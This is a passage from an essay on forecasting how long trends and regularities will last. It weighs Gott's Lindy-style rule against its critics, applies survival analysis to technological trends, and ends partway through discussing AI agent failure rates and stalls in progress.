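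The choice of version can change a decision. For the seven-year-old trend discussed earlier, Gott's rule gave a 22% chance of ending within two years. Under the version in which the mean remaining time equals the age, which is closer to what Mandelbrot and Taleb wrote, the chance is 40% and the median remaining time is 2.9 years. Taleb later suggested another mechanism, in which a thing's robustness drifts randomly and the thing ends when its robustness falls too low. Ord noted that this gives an exponent of 1/2. The seven-year-old trend would then have a 12% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining time of 21 years.

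"It's Lindy" could therefore mean 12%, 22% or 40%. A forecaster who knows only the trend's age has a reason to choose 22%, because the delta-t argument and the Jeffreys prior both give an exponent of 1, and Laplace's rule approaches it. To justify a different exponent, they would need to know something about how the trend ends.

### Looking again later

Under the Lindy estimate, the expected end gets later the longer something lasts. When the geyser has been erupting for 10 minutes, the visitor gives it an even chance of stopping by minute 20. If it is still erupting at minute 20, the visitor gives it an even chance of stopping by minute 40. The visitor can seem to be choosing a new prior each time, when a Bayesian should choose a prior once and then update it.

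Monton and Kierland showed that the two procedures agree. Applying Gott's rule afresh at minute 20 gives a 95% chance that the eruption will last another 31 seconds to 13 hours, ending between 20 minutes 31 seconds and 800 minutes after it began. The table compares this with what the visitor believed at minute 10.

| When the eruption ends | Probability at minute 10 | Probability at minute 20, if still erupting |
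|---|---|---|
| Before minute 20 | 50% | 0% |
| From minute 20 to 20 minutes 31 seconds | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| From 20 minutes 31 seconds to minute 800 | 47.5% | 95% |
| After minute 800 | 1.25% | 2.5% |

By minute 20, the visitor has learned that the eruption did not end in the last ten minutes. There was a 50% chance that it would, so ruling that out doubles the probability of every later ending time. The doubled probabilities are exactly those Gott's rule gives for an age of 20 minutes.

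Under Gott's rule, a regularity of age t has a t/X chance of lasting at least X in total. If it is still holding at any later age u, we update by Bayes' rule, dividing t/X by t/u, the chance of reaching age u. The result is u/X, which is what Gott's rule gives at age u. A forecaster who reapplies the rule every year will therefore always agree with one who applied it once and then updated.

The agreement depends on counting the random arrival only once. The extra factor of 1/T came from the visitor happening to arrive at minute 10. A visitor who then waits ten minutes is certain to see the geyser at minute 20, for any total duration of at least 20 minutes. Multiplying by 1/T again would produce an exponent of 2 and wrongly halve the chance of another 20 minutes, from 50% to 25%. The same applies to someone who checks on a regularity every six months. Each check that finds it still holding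 rules out the durations that would have ended by then, but it is not a new observation at a random moment.

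## Deciding whether age alone supports a prediction

If we come across something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is an even chance that at least half of the lifetime is still ahead. Gott's critics accept this arithmetic, which is the basis of his rule, but question whether it still helps once we also know the thing's age. The physicist Caves argued in 2000 and again in 2008 that it doesn't, and that a forecast must then rest on prior beliefs about how long such things last. The philosophers Monton and Kierland replied that age remains informative in many cases, even where Gott's exact figures are wrong.

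### From a random moment to a known age

Caves analysed the argument with an ensemble, an imaginary collection of many phenomena of the same kind. An example is a large park where geysers start erupting at random times over many years. On a random afternoon, a ranger marks every geyser that is erupting. About half of the marked geysers will be in the first half of their eruptions, and about a quarter will be in the first quarter, whether eruptions in the park tend to be long, short or all the same length. This is because the ranger is equally likely to see an eruption at any point in its course. Gott's rule is therefore correct for the marked geysers as a group.

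The ranger then reads the stopwatches and picks out the geysers that have been erupting for exactly 10 minutes. If every eruption in the park lasts 15 minutes, none of these will last at least another 10 minutes, but if every eruption lasts an hour, all of them will. The even split across the whole group therefore does not determine the split at any one age. To predict how long these eruptions will last, the ranger has to take the distribution of eruption lengths, remove everything under 10 minutes and rescale the rest. This is the calculation S(t + s)/S(t) from the kettle example, and it does not depend on the afternoon being random.

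On this view, Gott's reasoning at the Berlin Wall would have been sound if he had not known when the Wall went up. He could have given a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's history, though he could not have turned that into a number of years. But Gott knew that the Wall was eight years old. Caves held that Gott should therefore have started from his existing beliefs about the Wall's likely lifetime and ruled out any lifetime under eight years.

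### The length bias and the prior that Gott's rule needs

The Bayesian derivation of Gott's rule starts from a prior, but Caves found a mistake in how it updates. An observer is more likely to find a long-lasting thing in progress than a short-lived one. The derivation uses the age as evidence against long durations without first raising their probability to reflect this.

Suppose that half of all eruptions in a park last 20 minutes and half last 200 minutes. A visitor arrives at a random time and finds a geyser erupting. Its stopwatch shows that the eruption is in its tenth minute.

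| Group of eruptions | 20 minutes long | 200 minutes long |
|---|---|---|
| All that ever happen | 50% | 50% |
| In progress when the visitor arrives | 9% | 91% |
| In progress and in their tenth minute | 50% | 50% |

A 200-minute eruption lasts ten times as long as a 20-minute one, so the visitor is ten times as likely to arrive during it. But it is only a tenth as likely to be in its tenth minute when the visitor arrives. The two effects cancel. A visitor who started from 50% and counted only the second effect, leaving out the middle row, would wrongly give a 91% chance that the eruption was a short one.

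In general, finding the thing in progress multiplies the prior w(T) by the total duration T, and learning its age multiplies it by 1/T:

w(T) × T × 1/T = w(T), for T ≥ t.

The extra factor of T is the length bias. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, credited it to Buch's 1994 letter to *Nature* and tested it on radioactive decay, where the right answer is known. The chance that a nucleus decays in the next minute doesn't depend on its age. We have to include the factor of T to get the correct forecast, because without it the forecast depends on age.

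Gott's rule requires a posterior proportional to 1/T², where T is the total duration. If learning the age only rules out shorter durations, the prior must already be proportional to 1/T², so the Jeffreys prior of 1/T does not produce the rule. Under a 1/T² prior, an eruption is twice as likely to last between 10 and 20 minutes as between 20 and 40, and the hazard rate at any age is 1 divided by that age. The hazard is therefore 10% a year at ten years old and 1% a year at a hundred.

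Caves showed that, if every starting time is equally likely, this is the only prior that stays the same when we stretch the past and the future by the same factor. He therefore accepted Gott's rule as the best bet for something with no identifiable time scale, but he rejected the claim that the Copernican principle justifies the rule for everything.

### When a time scale is known

Caves gave three examples in which we know enough to see that the rule goes wrong.

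| Case | Forecast from Gott's rule | Forecast from what we know |
|---|---|---|
| An atom that has been in an excited state for 15 minutes, of a kind that stays excited for 20 minutes on average | 20% chance of at least another hour | 5% chance, whatever its age |
| A woman celebrating her 50th birthday | 50% chance of living to 100, and 33% of living to 150 | No realistic chance of living to 150 |
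| A 30-minute timer that has been running for 20 minutes | 67% chance of more than 10 minutes left | Exactly 10 minutes left |

In the last example, the timer will release poison gas into a locked room, so the person inside has good reason to prefer the right-hand column.

Buch had already raised the case of decay, and Gott conceded that his rule applies only when the decay rate is unknown. That is reasonable, since an atom of an unknown kind resembles the tenant's kettle.

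Monton and Kierland thought Caves had read Gott uncharitably. It would be silly to predict a class's length from how long it has been going if you know when it ends, and Gott never recommended this. He had written that real data on longevity should override his rule. Caves replied to such defences by listing what Gott had applied the rule to, including New York plays, General Motors and himself. At 46, Gott gave himself a 95% chance of living between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. Monton and Kierland also found a passage in which Gott invited readers to use the rule on their current relationships, and they agreed that this was a mistake.

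Most real cases are less clear than the timer because we know the time scale only roughly. Caves discussed the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. A journal depends on the people who run it and read it, so a human lifetime is a plausible time scale. One of his models gives *Nature* a constant hazard of one in 60 per year. Another lets the hazard fall with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule does. The table gives his long-range figures and adds the chance of closing within ten years, calculated from the same formulas.

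| Assumption | Closes within 10 years | Lasts another 123 years | Lasts another 492 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 8% | 50% | 20% |
| Hazard falls slowly with age | 11% | 31% | 3% |
| Constant hazard of 1 in 60 per year | 15% | 13% | 0.03% |

Caves did not claim that either model was right. The three forecasts for the next ten years are within a factor of two of each other, but the forecasts for 492 years differ by a factor of about 700. A rough time scale therefore matters much more for a distant forecast than for a near one.

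### Ignorance about what exists now

Monton and Kierland's first reply is that a forecaster's prior may already describe eruptions in progress. The factor of T converts beliefs about all eruptions that ever happen into beliefs about those in progress, so this forecaster does not need it. Monton and Kierland argued that rationality requires neither starting point, and that the Jeffreys prior can reasonably describe things that exist now. In their story, the visitor's ignorance of scale concerns geysers that are already erupting.

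Caves himself had noted that a 1/T² prior for all phenomena becomes the Jeffreys prior for those in progress. The two sides therefore agree on the forecast when the scale is completely unknown, but disagree about whether our ignorance is about all phenomena or only those in progress.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defended his prior with a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in a strange town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams the town has. The Jeffreys prior gives an even chance that there are at least 200. Critics pointed out that a person's home town is likely to be larger than a randomly chosen town, because more people live in large towns, and that this should change the answer for someone in their home town. Gott agreed that it does if we know how town sizes vary, but argued that it makes no difference if we don't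 know the scale.

His calculation assumes that the number of trams n follows an exponential distribution with an unknown rate λ. Weighting towns by size gives λ²n e^(−λn) for each λ. Averaging over λ with a Jeffreys prior then gives

∫ λ²n e^(−λn) × (1/λ) dλ = 1/n,

which is the Jeffreys prior again.

This works because everybody has a home town whether towns are generally large or small, so having one is no evidence about their typical size. But if a visitor could easily have found no geyser erupting, finding one is evidence that eruptions tend to be long, and the visitor has to account for the length bias.

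The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this a condition for using Gott's method. As Monton and Kierland quote him, the forecaster must be convinced that the "sampling interval co-varies with durations of the phenomenon". This means that the observation could only have been made while the phenomenon lasted, so a longer-lasting phenomenon could be observed over a longer period.

To illustrate the distinction, suppose half the diaries on a shelf have 20 pages and half have 200. If a friend picks a diary at random, opens it at a random page and reads out "page 10", the diary has a 91% chance of being short. Bostrom's condition holds here, since the friend was always going to choose a page from inside that diary. If the friend instead picks one page at random from all the pages on the shelf, the page is ten times as likely to come from a long diary. This offsets the evidence that "page 10" gives for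 a short one, so the two lengths are equally likely. Looking at the world at a random time is usually more like picking from all the pages, because we could have looked before the thing started or after it ended. Monton and Kierland accepted that cases which fully meet Bostrom's condition are somewhat far-fetched.

They also pointed out that Caves's factor of T depends on the assumption that things of the relevant kind start at random times. If we knew that every member of the class existed now, there would be no length bias. In a less extreme case, the factor might differ from T, so it would not cancel exactly, and the age would provide some information beyond ruling out shorter durations.

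Olum's more basic objection to the Jeffreys prior is that nobody really holds it. Gott had suggested making it finite with an upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years. Someone who spread their belief evenly over that many factors of ten would have given the newly built Berlin Wall about one chance in a million of lasting between one and 100,000 years. Anyone who finds this absurd already has some idea of how long walls last, so they don't hold the prior. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) calls the same prior, applied to the number of humans who will ever be born, fairly standard but contentious.

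Monton and Kierland largely accepted this kind of objection. They called the argument for the Jeffreys prior beautiful but usually not applicable in practice. The Sun's finite lifetime, for example, arguably limits how long anything on Earth can last. They suggested treating timescales alike only within a sensible range.

### The weaker effect of age

Monton and Kierland argue that in many circumstances, the older a thing is, the longer we should expect it to continue. This claim is more modest than Gott's rule. In their marriage example, we shouldn't give a couple who married a minute ago a 50% chance of separating within the next minute. But if we meet one couple who married weeks ago and another who married years ago, it is reasonable to expect the second marriage to last longer. We start from what we know about marriages, then adjust the forecast for the couple's time together, in the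 direction Gott predicted but by a different amount.

Caves's criticism does not refute this claim, because ruling out the shorter durations is enough to produce the effect seen in the mixed kettles. Greater age can also predict less remaining time, as it does for people past infancy. The prior determines which direction applies, so "age is informative" and "only the prior matters" can both be true of the same forecast.

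In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) called Gott's argument self-refuting and said that some versions of it conflict with Bayesian updating. In 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought Gott was mostly right. Caves did not change his mind. In 2008 he complained that the papers citing his earlier article had not understood it, including Monton and Kierland's reply and a 2001 paper by Ledford, Marriott and Crowder, *Lifetime prediction from only present age*.

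### Whether ignorance can support a forecast

In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, Sober objected to Gott's assumption that the present is a random moment in something's lifetime. This assumption is a factual claim about how the observation came about, and a lack of evidence against it does not make it true. Sober thought the facts counted against it for the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union and the human race.

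The relation between age and remaining time also varies between kinds of things. Sober cited the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found that within various groups of organisms, a genus or family's chance of going extinct does not depend on how long it has existed. Individual animals, however, have less time left as they age. Gott's rule assumes a third pattern, in which older things can be expected to last longer from now on. Sober saw no way to choose among the three without data, and wrote that if you have none, "you should go out and get some".

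Monton and Kierland granted that Sober's view is consistent, but they did not think many people could hold it. If one geyser has been erupting for seconds and another for millions of years, Sober's view implies that a visitor who knows nothing else should be no more surprised to see the ancient one stop than the new one. Monton and Kierland added that a forecaster may need an estimate while data are still being collected, and that for some questions no data are available.

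Both points seem right to me, but they apply at different times. A forecaster who can find comparable cases should do so before using Gott's rule, and should drop the rule once those cases support a better prediction.

### Plays, leaders and dogs

Gott tested his rule on all 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his paper. Ord reported that 42 had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% intervals. Gott also followed the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. By his 2007 count, the intervals had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided, a success rate of about 94%. The count assumed that none of those still in office would serve past the age of 100.

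These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the intervals are very wide. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, so its interval was 100 days to 415 years. Sober compared this to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. In 1996, Gott forecast that the Chicago White Sox would next win the World Series between 1999 and 5077, and he counted their 2005 win as a success. Caves calculated that the rule had given only a 10% chance of a win by then. If each of 30 clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability would have been 26%.

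A more demanding test is where Gott's date fell in each play's run. Sober printed a referee's count for the 38 plays that had closed by the start of 2002. The date fell in the first half of the run for 20 plays and in the second half for 18. It fell in the middle half for 18, while Gott's rule predicts 19. The six plays still running would mostly have added to the first-half count, so the split in the full sample is probably a little less even.

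But an even spread does not show that older plays have longer futures, because human lives pass the same test even though older people have less time left. Gott calculated from worldwide tables that 96% of the people alive in 1993 would die within the limits his formula set for them. To find out whether the rule works for something of known age, we have to test it on things of that age.

Olum compared Gott's rule with the run lengths of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. When run lengths were grouped into ranges that each doubled the last, the most common range was around 50 to 100 days. For a show that had been open for four days, Gott's rule gives a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but the true figure was 78%. Beyond the peak, and leaving out a few very long runs, the distribution of run lengths T fell roughly as 1/T^1.7, close to the 1/T² that Caves said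 the rule requires. On this fit, an established show has about a 62% chance of running as long again, compared with 50% under Gott's rule. The rule therefore worked fairly well for established shows but poorly for new ones.

Data on political leaders also provide direct evidence of an age effect. Gott cited a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that the time a leader had already been in power predicted further time in power better than any other variable they examined.

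Age alone is a poor basis for predicting how much longer an old dog will live. In 1999 Caves emailed his physics department and collected the ages of 24 pet dogs. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so by that rule he would gain $3,000 on average, with only an 11% chance of losing money overall. By June 2008 all six dogs had died, none having reached twice its 1999 age.

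Gott had turned the bet down. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quoted him saying "I don't do bets" and reported his view that this one was biased. He said his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. Gott later argued that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and expected his 95% intervals to hold for at least 22 of the 24. He was probably right, but anyone who uses the rule to make a forecast has one particular dog in mind and knows its age. We can recognise a 12-year-old dog as special only because we know how long dogs live, and someone who knows that doesn't need Gott's rule.

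### Calibration and accuracy

Ord explained how the rule can do so well on whole groups and so badly on old dogs. Forecasts are calibrated if the things they give a 50% chance happen half the time. Suppose we estimate everyone's remaining lifetime once in each year of their life, always using the Lindy estimate. Half of our estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. The estimate is therefore calibrated over random moments in people's lives, but it can still be far off for any given person.

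An artificial example shows the problem at its worst. Suppose that every dog lives for exactly 12 years.

| Age of the dog | Chance of living as long again under Gott's rule | Share of dogs that do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 100% |
| 5 years | 50% | 100% |
| 7 years | 50% | 0% |
| 10 years | 50% | 0% |
| Age at a random moment | 50% | 50% |

The rule is exactly right in the bottom row and as wrong as possible in every other row. At random moments in the dog's life, the Lindy estimate of the remaining time is off by six years on average. Always guessing "six more years", regardless of the dog's age, would also be too high half the time and too low half the time, but it would be off by only three years on average. Someone who knew how long dogs live would predict the remaining time exactly.

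Gott's forecast for Bill Clinton is a real example of this. In May 1993, Clinton had been president for 127 days. Gott's rule gave a 95% interval of 3 to 4,953 more days, and Clinton left office 2,795 days later, so Gott counted the forecast as a success. But the rule also gave Clinton only a 9% chance of completing his first term and a 4% chance of serving as long as he did. Anyone who knew that American presidents serve four-year terms could have done much better. Gott himself combined the constitutional rules with the records of earlier presidents and got an interval of 226 to 2,796 days. He compared the two intervals to a blurry telescope and a sharp one that can both correctly locate the same star. This defends the wide interval but doesn't make the probabilities inside it useful.

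Ord noted that the Lindy estimate is both calibrated and accurate only when it equals the true median remaining time, as it does for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

Predictions from age alone are calibrated over moments spread evenly across whole lifetimes. Over everything that exists today, they are calibrated only if such things have been starting at a steady rate. If many more have started recently, most of those in existence are young, and more than half have longer left than they have already lasted. A success rate measured on long-established institutions may therefore not apply to a fast-growing field.

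### Two conditions to check

Gott's rule is a reasonable default when the forecaster knows of no time scale and the thing's age had nothing to do with why they are looking at it now.

Checking the first condition means looking for anything that suggests how long the regularity should last, such as a record of similar cases, a planned end date, a resource that will run out or a part that wears. A quick test, the misread stopwatch, is to ask whether the same numbers would still seem right if the age were four days or four centuries instead of four years.

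Gott's rule can still be useful when we know a little about the scale. If we know only an upper limit on the total duration, we can take the rule's forecast, remove everything beyond the limit and rescale the rest.

| Longest possible total duration | Chance of lasting as long again |
|---|---|
| No limit | 50% |
| 100 times the present age | 49% |
| 10 times the present age | 44% |
| 4 times the present age | 33% |
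| 2 times the present age | 0% |

A forecaster can ignore a limit on how long a regularity can last if that limit is a hundred times the regularity's present age, but should account for a limit only a few times that age. A forecaster who also knows how long such regularities typically last should start from that duration instead.

The second condition is that there is no observation selection effect. Gott gave the example of a wedding. A guest should not use the age of the marriage to predict how long it will last, because the guest was invited to see it begin and would have been there whether it lasted one year or fifty.

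Monton and Kierland made the same point with an example about a tour bus. Suppose a visitor knows that either all geysers erupt for an hour or all of them erupt for years, but doesn't know which. The bus takes the visitor to see a geyser start erupting, then leaves some minutes later. The visitor would have seen the same thing in either case, so the eruption's young age is no evidence that eruptions are short. If the bus instead happened to pass a geyser that had started erupting a few minutes earlier, that would be evidence that eruptions last an hour, provided the visitor would have come across some erupting geyser either way.

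A special moment causes this problem only if it is special in relation to the start or the end. In another of the paper's examples, a ranger takes the visitor to see a geyser turn purple, which happens once in each eruption. If the visitor has no idea whether this comes early or late, the geyser's age is as informative as it would be on any other visit.

A forecaster can therefore ask, "Would I be making this forecast today if the regularity were much older, or much further from its end?" People often notice a trend because someone has just announced it. The trend is then young for the same reason a marriage is young at a wedding, so Gott's rule will tend to predict too early an end, and the age can be treated only as a lower limit on the total duration. People also look at a trend because it has begun to falter. The rule will then tend to predict too late an end, and the forecast should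 be based mainly on the signs of trouble.

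## Using the lifetimes of similar regularities

A forecaster who knows how long similar regularities lasted can use those lifetimes instead of an ignorance prior. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class. For regularities in AI, a forecaster has to use cases from other technologies, and the forecast depends heavily on which ones they choose.

### Eight technical regularities

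| Regularity | Start | End | Duration in years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate for AI agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 0.7 | A new analysis found that the rate falls during a task |
| OpenAI's recipe for dividing compute between model size and data | January 2020 | March 2022 | 2.2 | Experiments at DeepMind favoured more data |
| Growth in processor clock speed | 1971 | About 2000 | 29 | Faster chips used too much power |
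| Dennard scaling | 1974 | 2007 | 33 | Limits on voltage and on the thickness of insulation |
| Falling solar costs | 1975 | Still holding | 51 so far | |
| Moore's law | 1965 | Still holding, but more slowly | 61 so far | |
| Gradual rise in the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts | 1911 | 1987 | 76 | A new kind of material caused a jump |
| Falling construction costs of coal power plants | About 1900 | About 1980 | 80 | Costs began to rise |

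Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors need less voltage, so a chip's power use per unit of area stays the same as its transistors shrink. In *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues traced the rule to a 1974 article by Robert Dennard. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates its end to 2007. By then, engineers were struggling to get the voltage below one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked current if it was less than seven atoms thick. But the rule had never held exactly. Danowitz and colleagues found that processors stayed at 5 volts for several generations while their transistors shrank, and that voltage later fell only with roughly the square root of transistor size.

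The end of growth in clock speed is also hard to date. Danowitz and colleagues put it at 2000, while The Shape of Code puts it at 2007. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that overall processor performance grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004.

Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, still holds only if it is defined loosely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* reported that the three leading chipmakers all planned further generations of smaller transistors. But the doubling began to slow around 2000, and by 2018 chips were behind Moore's prediction by a factor of roughly 15.

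Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that the cost of building solar power has fallen by an average of 12% a year since 1975. The coal case comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, and the superconductor case from Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*. In 1987 a new ceramic superconducted at over 90 kelvin, although physicists had thought that theory ruled out superconduction above about 30.

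In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

### The failure rate of AI agents

The shortest-lived regularity in the table concerns how often AI agents fail at long tasks. METR tests agents mostly on software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. In May 2025 Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, so that each extra minute of task length carries the same risk of failure. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

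Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is

exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the time scale and κ determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is greater than 1, and falls if κ is less than 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The estimate for humans was about 0.37. The table shows the difference κ makes for an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

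| | Constant hazard | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 10-minute tasks | 89% | 79% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published twelve days later, Ord gave up the constant rate. He was convinced because κ, which equals 1 when the rate is constant, was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since the Weibull curve's extra parameter guarantees that it fits at least as well. It is less clear what should replace the constant rate. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, yet Ord noted that the longest task with 99% success is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve.

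Hamilton also cautioned that longer tasks in the data tend to be harder, which makes the two effects difficult to separate. As with the mixed kettles, the hazard may fall partly because an agent that has got through the first hour is more likely to be working on a task it can do.

The agents had not changed between May and January. The constant rate was a mistaken description that people accepted for eight months, and the 2020 recipe was a similar mistake. But clock speed really did grow for decades and then stop. A safety plan can fail in either way, but one based on a mistaken description is unsound from the start, and watching for changes in the technology won't reveal the problem.

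### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The solar cost trend and Moore's law are censored cases, meaning that they have not ended yet and we know only their minimum duration. Leaving them out, or treating them as if they ended today, would make regularities look too short-lived. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, published in 1958, uses each censored case for as long as it has been observed and then drops it.

At each age when something ends, we count the cases still under observation, n, and the cases that end, d. The estimated survival function is the product of the shares that get through each of these ages:

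S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n), over all ending ages up to t.

| Age in years | Under observation | Ended | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 2.2 | 7 | 1 | 7/8 × 6/7 = 75% |
| 29 | 6 | 1 | 63% |
| 33 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 76 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Between ages 33 and 76, the number under observation falls from four to two because solar costs and Moore's law drop out at 51 and 61. Their removal doesn't lower the curve, but it makes each later ending lower the curve by more. Leaving them out from the start would have reduced the share surviving past 33 years from 50% to 33%.

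The share of regularities surviving to age two is 87.5% and the share surviving to age four is 75%, so a two-year-old regularity has an 86% chance (75/87.5) of lasting another two years. Its median remaining time is 74 years, because the curve falls below half of 87.5% at age 76. The Lindy estimate of the median is two more years, which gives the regularity a 50% chance of lasting that long.

The sample is too small to rule out the Lindy estimate. Of the seven cases that reached age two, six reached age four. Even if the cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true chance of surviving from age two to age four would run from 42% to over 99%. They are not independent, because clock speed and Dennard scaling both ended when chips began to use too much power.

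### How selection produces the 74 years

The older trends are in the table because they lasted, which is survivorship bias. Few people write histories of short-lived chip trends, so one that ended at age three had little chance of being included. Six of the seven cases that reached age two were long-lived industrial trends, which provide almost no evidence about the risk of ending between ages two and four. The two AI cases have the opposite bias, since they are well known partly because somebody overturned them.

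Survival analysts correct for survivorship bias by counting a case only from the age at which it could have entered the sample. Suppose an industrial trend has to last ten years before anyone would list it. Then the only case under observation at age 2.2 years is OpenAI's recipe, which ended at that age. With this correction, the estimated chance of lasting from age two to age four falls from 86% to zero because it depends on that one case.

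Restricting the class to AI doesn't solve the problem. If we add readable reasoning (2.2 years old), refusal (4.0 years) and smooth improvement (6.9 years) as censored cases, the chance is 75%, but these three are on the list partly because they have survived.

| Reference class | Chance that a two-year-old regularity lasts two more years | Median remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| All eight cases | 86% | 74 years |
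| The two AI cases that ended | 0% | 0.2 years |
| Those two and three AI regularities that still hold | 75% | Over 4.9 years |
| None (Gott's rule) | 50% | 2 years |

Single cases can also change the estimates a lot. If we count Moore's law as having ended around 2000, the median remaining time for a two-year-old regularity falls from 74 years to 33. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) described a trend in small arms that has held since at least the year 1200, the longest its authors knew of for any technology. If we included that trend, the survival curve would level off at 19%. But the study identified the trend only in hindsight, using a kind of measure that by definition follows a regular course over time.

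It also isn't obvious what counts as one case. Astral Codex Ten described the air-speed record as the product of three or four generations of technology. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it, and the last stopped improving at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The record's rise could count as one long-lived regularity or several shorter ones. The same ambiguity arises in AI progress whenever a new training method replaces an old one.

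### Studies that choose cases by a rule

Farmer and Lafond avoided relying on famous examples by taking whatever cost records they could find. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they took past dates, calculated the average rate of change over the five years before each date, and extrapolated it for up to 20 years. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

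In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. If m is the number of past yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second from misjudging the trend's rate. The two are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. A trend's age matters here too, because a longer record makes the rate easier to estimate.

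Real squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well for forecasts of nearly every length. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless.

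This is good evidence that technological trends tend to persist, though the selection rule probably makes them look more persistent than they are. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over their full record. A forecaster in the past would not have had the full record, and the rule tends to exclude trends that started well and then reversed. The 13 excluded technologies include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The results held when Farmer and Lafond removed half the technologies at random, but this does not test for bias in the original selection.

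*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that these cost forecasts were only slightly more accurate when based on cumulative production than when based on calendar time.

Many forecasters instead assume that a trend will level off. In the studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed, the most widely used curve was the S-curve, which has a built-in upper limit. A trend may well have such a limit, but forecasters often place it too early. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of solar power, whose rapid growth continued even though official forecasts kept predicting it would end.

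Baumgärtner and Farmer showed that a trend's parts can persist for different lengths of time. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the overall decline should slow even if both trends continue. Financing costs for wind and solar fell by about 1% a year from the 1990s until 2020. They rose after 2022 along with interest rates, a change that nobody could have predicted from data on turbines or solar panels.

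### Jumps and stalls

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technological progress, partly to provide a baseline for AI. Grace reported that the group found ten events in 38 trends that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump. The chance for technology in general is probably lower, because the group chose many of the trends because it suspected they contained a jump.

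Much smaller changes than these would trouble a safety planner. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. So the old rate may not resume after a jump.

Whether a jump breaks a trend also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But an accelerating curve fitted the data better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

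Uneven progress is normal at a fine scale. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components to follow 29 measures of performance, such as the speed of memory chips. They defined an advance as a year in which the best products improved by at least 26%. Most runs of consecutive advances (78%) lasted only one year, so a forecaster who declared a trend over after one flat year would raise many false alarms. In a larger set of 204 measures, adding data on competition and the range of products on sale did not improve predictions of the next advance.

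Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, provide some support for forecasting from age, but for stalls instead of trends. They studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks. In every field, the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next record tended to take. Their model puts the chance that a stall lasts for at least w more attempts at roughly

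1/(1 + w/Q) × 1/(1 + w/n),

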